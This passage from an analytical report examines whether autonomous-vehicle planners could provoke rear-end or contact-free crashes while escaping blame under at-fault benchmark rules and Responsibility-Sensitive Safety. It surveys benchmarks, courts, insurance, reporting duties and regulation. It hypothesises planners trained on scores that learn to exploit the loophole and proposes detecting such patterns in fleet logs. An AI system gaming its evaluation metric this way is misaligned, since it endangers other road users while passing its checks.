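In its standard form, IDM has no reaction time and no lapses of attention. A follower controlled by it starts to brake as soon as the ego vehicle does, so most needless stops appear harmless. Provoked collisions usually depend on an inattentive driver, such as one who looks at his phone for three seconds, and neither kind of simulation includes such a driver. If two IDM cars collided further back, the score would not change, because it covers only the ego vehicle's own collisions.

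Reactive traffic also removes most of the reason for excusing rear-end hits, since few of them are now artefacts of the simulation. In Li and colleagues' tests with reactive traffic, the planners TransFuser and GaussianFusion each had at-fault collisions in 32 runs, so they look equal if only at-fault collisions are counted. But GaussianFusion also had eight collisions that the rule excused, and TransFuser had one. The paper does not explain this difference, which may have nothing to do with provocation. If the benchmark reported all collisions, researchers would at least see the difference and could investigate it.

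Newer versions of NAVSIM have improved the simulated traffic more than the at-fault rule. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents NAVSIM v2, which adds cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and tests for traffic lights and driving direction. It then retests the planner from several artificial starting points near where its first plan could have ended. NAVSIM v2 keeps the at-fault test and waives any penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule.

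Log replay is also still in use. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (November 2026) applies the v2 score to one test set with replayed traffic and to another with 5,462 reactive continuations. *FPD-Drive* (October 2026) describes the scoring for both versions, each of which multiplies the score by a term for at-fault collisions. Outside research papers, Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics* describes a version adapted to evaluate its open-source driving system.

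Other researchers are replacing IDM with cars that learn from recorded traffic. In hard scenarios in *nuPlan-R* (2025), this change lowers the score of PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner, from 75.2 to 67.3 out of 100. The score of the human driver's recorded path rises from 68.8 to 85.9, which suggests that IDM traffic responds unnaturally even to normal driving. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a separate study by Hagedorn and colleagues, which found that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. Tests with learned traffic may still underestimate provocation, because ordinary recordings contain few crashes to learn from.

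### Whether planners have exploited the rule

Some planners are now trained on benchmark scores. *NAVSIM* reports that the winner of its 2024 challenge learned to predict the component scores of many possible paths and used the predictions to choose among them. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its training reward from the same score it uses for evaluation. If the at-fault rule has a loophole, such planners are the most likely to learn to exploit it.

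A brief search found no published case of a planner exploiting the rule, and the closest evidence suggests that planners do not. In log replay, Li and colleagues found that the ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before only 6 per cent of excused collisions. However, at least three of their four planners were trained mainly to imitate human drivers, so they had little opportunity to learn that the score does not account for the car behind. The result is therefore weak evidence about planners trained on the score itself.

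There is better evidence that planners adapt to the traffic in which they train. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested a planner that had learned by driving among copies of itself. Its at-fault collision rate was lowest among those copies and substantially higher in every other kind of traffic. These collisions counted against the planner, so it was not exploiting a rule that excused them. But a planner that trains among followers who always brake in time could likewise come to depend on this, and then brake too sharply in front of people who don't.

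None of these benchmarks rewards a planner for making others crash, the way Zhang and colleagues rewarded their attacking car. A planner that isn't penalized for being hit from behind has no incentive to seek out tailgaters, but it will brake hard in front of one whenever that improves its score, and any resulting collision won't count in its training or its test result.

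## How law and the public judge a driver who provokes a crash

A court deciding who pays for a crash can consider whether the driver in front behaved reasonably, as well as who hit whom, and it can split the loss between the two drivers. Legal fault is therefore wider than formal responsibility under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and a company could lose a lawsuit over a collision for which its vehicle was not formally responsible.

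### When the rear driver can shift the blame

Many American states presume that a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead was negligent, so the driver in front does not have to prove what the rear driver was doing. The rear driver can rebut the presumption with evidence of another cause, such as unexpected brake failure.

A sudden stop can be such an explanation. In Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales (2001), Florida's Supreme Court held that an abrupt stop counts only if it comes at a time and place where the following driver could not reasonably expect it. Drivers have to expect braking at a junction or in a queue. A full stop from 20 m/s on an empty road is much harder to expect, so the follower in the worked example would have a good argument.

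The same court went further in Birge v. Charron (2012). A motorcycle ran into the back of a car, and the motorcycle's injured passenger sued the car's driver. The trial court relied on the presumption and ruled for the car's driver without a trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the presumption no longer applies once there is evidence that the front driver was also negligent, and that a jury then decides how to divide the fault.

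Traffic codes can supply part of that evidence. California forbids drivers to stop on a highway in a way that blocks normal traffic unless safety or the law requires the stop, and German law forbids hard braking without a compelling reason.

It is hard to prove that a human driver in front stopped needlessly, because the driver can claim to have braked for a dog. An automated vehicle records what its sensors detected and when it braked, so it should be easier to determine whether the stop was needed. But the company holds the recording, and the injured person may have to sue to get it.

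### Sharing the loss

Suppose the follower in the worked example loses $100,000, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on him for following too closely and 40 per cent on the company operating the ego vehicle. In California he recovers $40,000. In Florida, which changed its rule in 2023, he generally recovers nothing because he bears more than half the fault. In Virginia he would usually recover nothing even if his share of the fault were small. His passenger, who did nothing wrong, could claim in all three states.

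A planner that provokes only tailgaters would therefore cost its operator far more in some states than in others, for identical driving.

Negligence also depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose calculating this for automated vehicles with a formula that American judges have used since the 1940s. An actor may be liable if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. (Lawyers more often treat the formula as a test of whether the precaution was reasonable, but the arithmetic is the same.)

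Kraus and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling onto a busy highway, where a child may follow. If the automated vehicle stopped abruptly, the car behind would run into it, so they count that crash as part of the burden of stopping, which comes to 1,878,000. This is larger than the expected loss from driving on, 868,190, so the vehicle is not liable for failing to stop. In a quiet neighbourhood, where nobody is close behind, the burden is only 28,000 and the vehicle should have stopped.

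The highway figure is slightly more than the 1,869,000 assigned to a death, so the calculation in effect treats a fatal rear-end crash as certain. If the chance of such a death were below about 46 per cent, the vehicle would have to stop instead. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on predicting what the driver behind will do.

Under the formula, a needless stop is negligent if it carries any expected loss, because not braking imposes no burden and even saves time. If one needless hard stop in a thousand causes a serious injury, which Kraus and colleagues value at 162,000, the expected loss is 162 per stop. A planner that braked at moments a hundred times as dangerous would raise it to 16,200.

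Kraus and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle could be more culpable than a person in some manoeuvres because it can predict more. Its sensors have usually measured the gap to the car behind, which a human driver may not have noticed.

### Liability without contact

Under negligence law, a careless driver can generally be liable for a crash without touching anyone. The injured person has to show that the careless driving helped cause the crash, which is harder when that driver has left the scene.

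German law makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for harm arising from its operation, even without proof of fault. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this can include a crash in which the vehicle touched nothing, provided that the way it was driven, or some other influence it had on traffic, contributed to the harm. Its mere presence nearby is not enough. A needless stop that led to a collision further back could meet that test, although each extra car between the stopped vehicle and the collision makes the contribution harder to prove.

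Insurance rules can be narrower. In California, a driver's own cover for injuries caused by an unidentified vehicle normally applies only if there was physical contact. This rule makes it harder for drivers to blame an imaginary car for their own mistakes, but it also excludes people whom a real vehicle forced off the road without touching them. If nobody connects a robotaxi with a crash behind it, the victims may be unable to sue a company or claim under this cover.

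### Crashes staged for money

Some people already provoke collisions on purpose because they know whom an insurer will blame. In a fraud known in the United States as the swoop and squat, one driver pulls in front of the victim. An accomplice then cuts in ahead of that driver, who brakes hard so that the victim hits the car from behind. The accomplice drives away, and the people in the struck car claim compensation for injuries that are hard to disprove, typically to the neck.

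The scheme contains both forms of provoked collision. The struck car is in the position of an ego vehicle that stops needlessly and is hit, and the accomplice is in the position of one that provokes a crash without making contact. The accomplice might break the RSS rule against reckless cut-ins, but the car that brakes need not break any basic rule. The harm can extend beyond insurers. In 2011, a gang staged a crash on the A40 in Buckinghamshire that killed a woman who had no part in the fraud.

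The fraud shows that people with ordinary cars and no special knowledge of the driver behind can exploit simple fault rules. It doesn't show how often a planner would find the same trick, since the fraudsters know the rule and are paid for using it.

The law judges staged crashes mainly by the driver's intent. California makes it a crime to cause a collision for the purpose of making a fraudulent claim, so it is no defense that the car behind should have left more room. Investigators rarely have direct proof of that purpose from a single crash, so they look for repetition, such as the same passengers, lawyers or clinics appearing in several claims. In New Orleans, lawyers defending trucking firms noticed dozens of similar collisions between trucks and cars full of passengers. Federal prosecutors eventually charged more than 60 people.

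### Looking for a pattern in fleet logs

Criminal intent applies to people, and a planner has no finances from which a jury could infer a motive. But if a misdirected planner timed its braking by what was behind it, the braking would show a statistical pattern, and a fleet's logs could reveal that pattern much sooner than a series of insurance claims.

In the American freeway data, 5 per cent of gaps at 35 to 50 mph were under 14 metres. Investigators could collect every needless hard stop that a fleet made at those speeds with a vehicle following. If the stops were unrelated to how close the follower was, about one in 20 should involve a gap under 14 metres. Among 20 stops, five or more would involve such a gap by chance only about once in 400 times. This test requires no crashes, but investigators would need to adjust the 5 per cent for the roads where the fleet drives.

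Such a result would show that the follower affected the braking, but not why. The faults in Cruise's software would have produced the same result, because close followers triggered them. Engineers could replay the logged scenes with the follower moved back to see whether the braking disappears, but it would also disappear if a prediction error had caused it. Comparing the software's predictions with what happened would reveal more. If a planner, unlike Cruise's software, predicted the follower's movement correctly and still braked in front of him, the cause would more likely be its goal than its perception.

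For many legal purposes, why the software provokes collisions would matter less than what the company knew. A product can be legally defective even if nobody meant any harm. Once a company has seen the pattern of collisions, continuing to run the software looks like conscious disregard of a danger, which can justify punitive damages in many states. That gives companies a reason to fix the fault quickly, but it may also make them reluctant to look for it.

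### Nilsson v. General Motors

The first known lawsuit over a crash with a self-driving car involved an ambiguous manoeuvre, and no court ever decided who was at fault. On 7 December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise was driving itself along Oak Street in San Francisco, with a safety driver at the wheel. According to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, the car began moving from the centre lane to the left lane, then abandoned the change because the gap had shrunk. The car and a motorcycle passing on its right collided as the car returned to the centre lane.

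The rider, Oscar Nilsson, had been behind the Bolt and started to pass when it moved left. His complaint alleged that the car "suddenly veered back" into his lane and knocked him to the ground, injuring his neck and shoulder (Cook, 2018, *GM sued by motorcyclist injured in crash involving self-driving car*). He sued General Motors for negligence in federal court in January 2018, seeking more than $75,000.

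General Motors, however, reported to California's regulators that Nilsson had been riding between two lines of vehicles and had just moved into the centre lane when he "glanced the side" of the Bolt, wobbled and fell. Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018) also quotes the company's account of the police report, in which he had merged "before it was safe to do so".

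An RSS analysis would depend on which of them was moving sideways towards the other once the gap between them became unsafe. On Nilsson's account, only the Bolt was moving sideways, so it would be responsible. On the company's account, both may have been, and they could share responsibility. Either way, the Bolt would not be faulted simply for starting a lane change and then abandoning it, although that was what drew the rider forward.

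The police finding did not end the dispute, because an officer's opinion on fault does not bind a civil court. The two sides told the court in late May 2018 that they had settled, and Insurance Journal (2018) reported that they expected to finish the details by the end of June. General Motors admitted no fault. A settlement may reflect the cost of a trial or the risk of bad publicity as much as the merits, so the case does not establish that an aborted lane change is negligent. Still, a rider whom the police blamed was able to bring a claim that the company chose to settle.

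### What companies must report in the United States

American law requires companies to report some crashes in which their vehicles made no contact. The federal highway safety agency's standing order, whose current version took effect in June 2025, applies even if somebody merely alleges that the vehicle contributed to the crash. Understanding AI found two such crashes among the Waymo reports it reviewed, including the one near the Golden Gate Bridge.

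For an automated driving system, the deadline depends on how serious the crash is:

| Result of the crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a tow-away, or any vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days of learning of it |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the following month, but only if the automated vehicle was the sole vehicle involved or struck something |

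The duty to report a crash begins when the company has "notice", which NHTSA defines broadly enough to include news reports, lawsuits and the company's own vehicle reports. But a robotaxi may drive on before a pile-up happens three cars behind it. If nobody tells the company about the pile-up and its software does not flag it, the company has no duty to report it.

In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) confirmed that the agency would keep its definitions of "notice" and "crash". It said the limits on reporting minor crashes should filter out many cases where another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. The ego vehicle in the worked example is stationary when the follower hits it, so a light bump after a needless stop would be left out of the record, though a crash at 39 km/h would normally cause enough damage to be reported. NHTSA acknowledged that automation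 can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but considers minor bumps less useful for finding defects.

The agency also declined to require reports of near misses or total mileage, because of the burden on companies. Without this data, outsiders cannot tell how often a fleet's vehicles stop needlessly or what was behind them when they did. The agency can demand such data once something has prompted an investigation, as it did when it asked Zoox to count its hard-braking events.

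The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act on a pattern without a finding of fault. In July 2026, its head told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Pre-deployment rules are at an earlier stage. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda lists a plan to seek comment on tests of how automated vehicles behave and on measures for predicting and tracking safety outcomes. A track test with an inattentive driver behind the automated vehicle could reveal a needless stop before anyone was hurt, if NHTSA chose to include one.

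### International and British rules

The United Nations forum that writes vehicle standards adopted UN Regulation 185, its first regulation for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Such regulations normally enter into force about six months after adoption, which would be early 2027. They bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States is not one of them.

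An older UN regulation, number 157, already in force for automated lane-keeping, requires that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, which closely resembles the fifth rule of RSS. "Cause" is broader than "be responsible for", and a needless stop in front of a vehicle following closely arguably causes a foreseeable crash.

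Regulation 185 sets a more general standard. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, says a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, avoid collisions, and not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users. None of these requirements depends on who would be to blame. A careful driver does not stop on an open road for no reason, so a planner that did so would fail to meet the standard even if it obeyed every RSS rule.

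Another clause forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes guidance on this clause that Britain proposed in April 2026. The guidance would clarify that a vehicle may still do normal things that force others to adjust, such as joining a motorway or slowing for a red light. Applying it would involve the same difficulty as a ban on needless braking, since somebody has to decide which interference is normal and which is unreasonable.

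Under the regulation, much of that judgement depends on the manufacturer's evidence. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), company procedures and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Draft guidance also lets manufacturers choose how to define the competent and careful driver. A manufacturer could try to define this driver by at-fault crashes alone. If an approval authority accepted that definition, the regulation would in practice have the same gap as RSS, even though its wording does not.

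Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar phrase but adds a second test. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second test covers provoked collisions, including contact-free ones, because it counts deaths regardless of fault. But it applies to the roads as a whole, so a fleet that prevented a hundred crashes and provoked ten could satisfy it. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

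British law on compensation is also unusually broad. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a vehicle that was driving itself wholly or partly caused an accident, its insurer must pay. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was negligent, although the victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. The tailgater in the worked example might recover some compensation, and his passenger should recover in full.

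### Whom people blame

Moral judgements can follow the same pattern as these causal rules. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines three friends who race each other into the road in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or swerve into a bystander. Kauppinen argues that she should not swerve, because the three created the danger and it would be unfair to shift the harm onto someone who did nothing. On this view, it is enough that the three chose to do something with a foreseeable risk, even if they don't deserve to be hurt.

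The friends put another person in a position where someone has to be harmed, though they threaten no one themselves. A vehicle does much the same when it stops needlessly and the car behind has to swerve. On this view, whoever creates the situation should bear more of the harm, whereas an RSS analysis would cover only the vehicles that collide. The tailgater also took a risk, so the principle would divide the harm rather than free him of all responsibility.

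*Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"* discusses an automated car that stops at a green light for a pedestrian and is hit from behind. It blames the rear driver rather than the automated car, and points out that unexpected behaviour need not be reckless. But it considers the pedestrian perhaps at least as much to blame as the rear driver, because the pedestrian's recklessness started the chain of events. If there were no pedestrian, the car's own stop would start the chain, and the same reasoning would put much of the blame on whoever designed or operates the car.

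Public opinion may be harsher still. Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, and colleagues ran experiments in which people read about crashes where one vehicle was not at fault. Participants held that vehicle's maker more liable when the vehicle was automated than when a person was driving. The researchers attribute this to the attention an automated vehicle attracts, which makes it easier to imagine what the vehicle could have done to avoid the crash.

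When an automated vehicle stops needlessly, people can easily imagine it driving on instead, so they will probably blame it strongly if they know about the stop. But the experiments also imply that people blame automated vehicles that could have done little to prevent a crash, such as one waiting at a red light. A company facing that reaction has a reason to avoid every kind of crash, and less reason to distinguish the ones it provoked from the rest. Answers to a written scenario are also only a rough guide to what a jury would decide after hearing evidence from both sides.

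### How soon the limit takes effect

Courts, regulators and the public can all hold a company to account for collisions in which its vehicle is not at fault under RSS. They mostly do so after people have been hurt, and the company then has to change the planner. The recalls at Cruise and Zoox followed this pattern. Regulators can intervene earlier through approval rules, but "unreasonable risk" is a standard for officials to apply and does not quantify the injuries that may follow.

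The delay matters more for a fleet than for one bad driver. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis with the same software each drive ten hours a day, and a fault makes them provoke one minor crash per 10,000 hours, or one a day across the fleet. Under the American order, a company that learns of a minor crash on the first of the month has until the 15th of the next month to report it, so about 45 crashes could happen before the first report is due. A planner that was good at selecting opportunities to provoke crashes could cause many more in that time.
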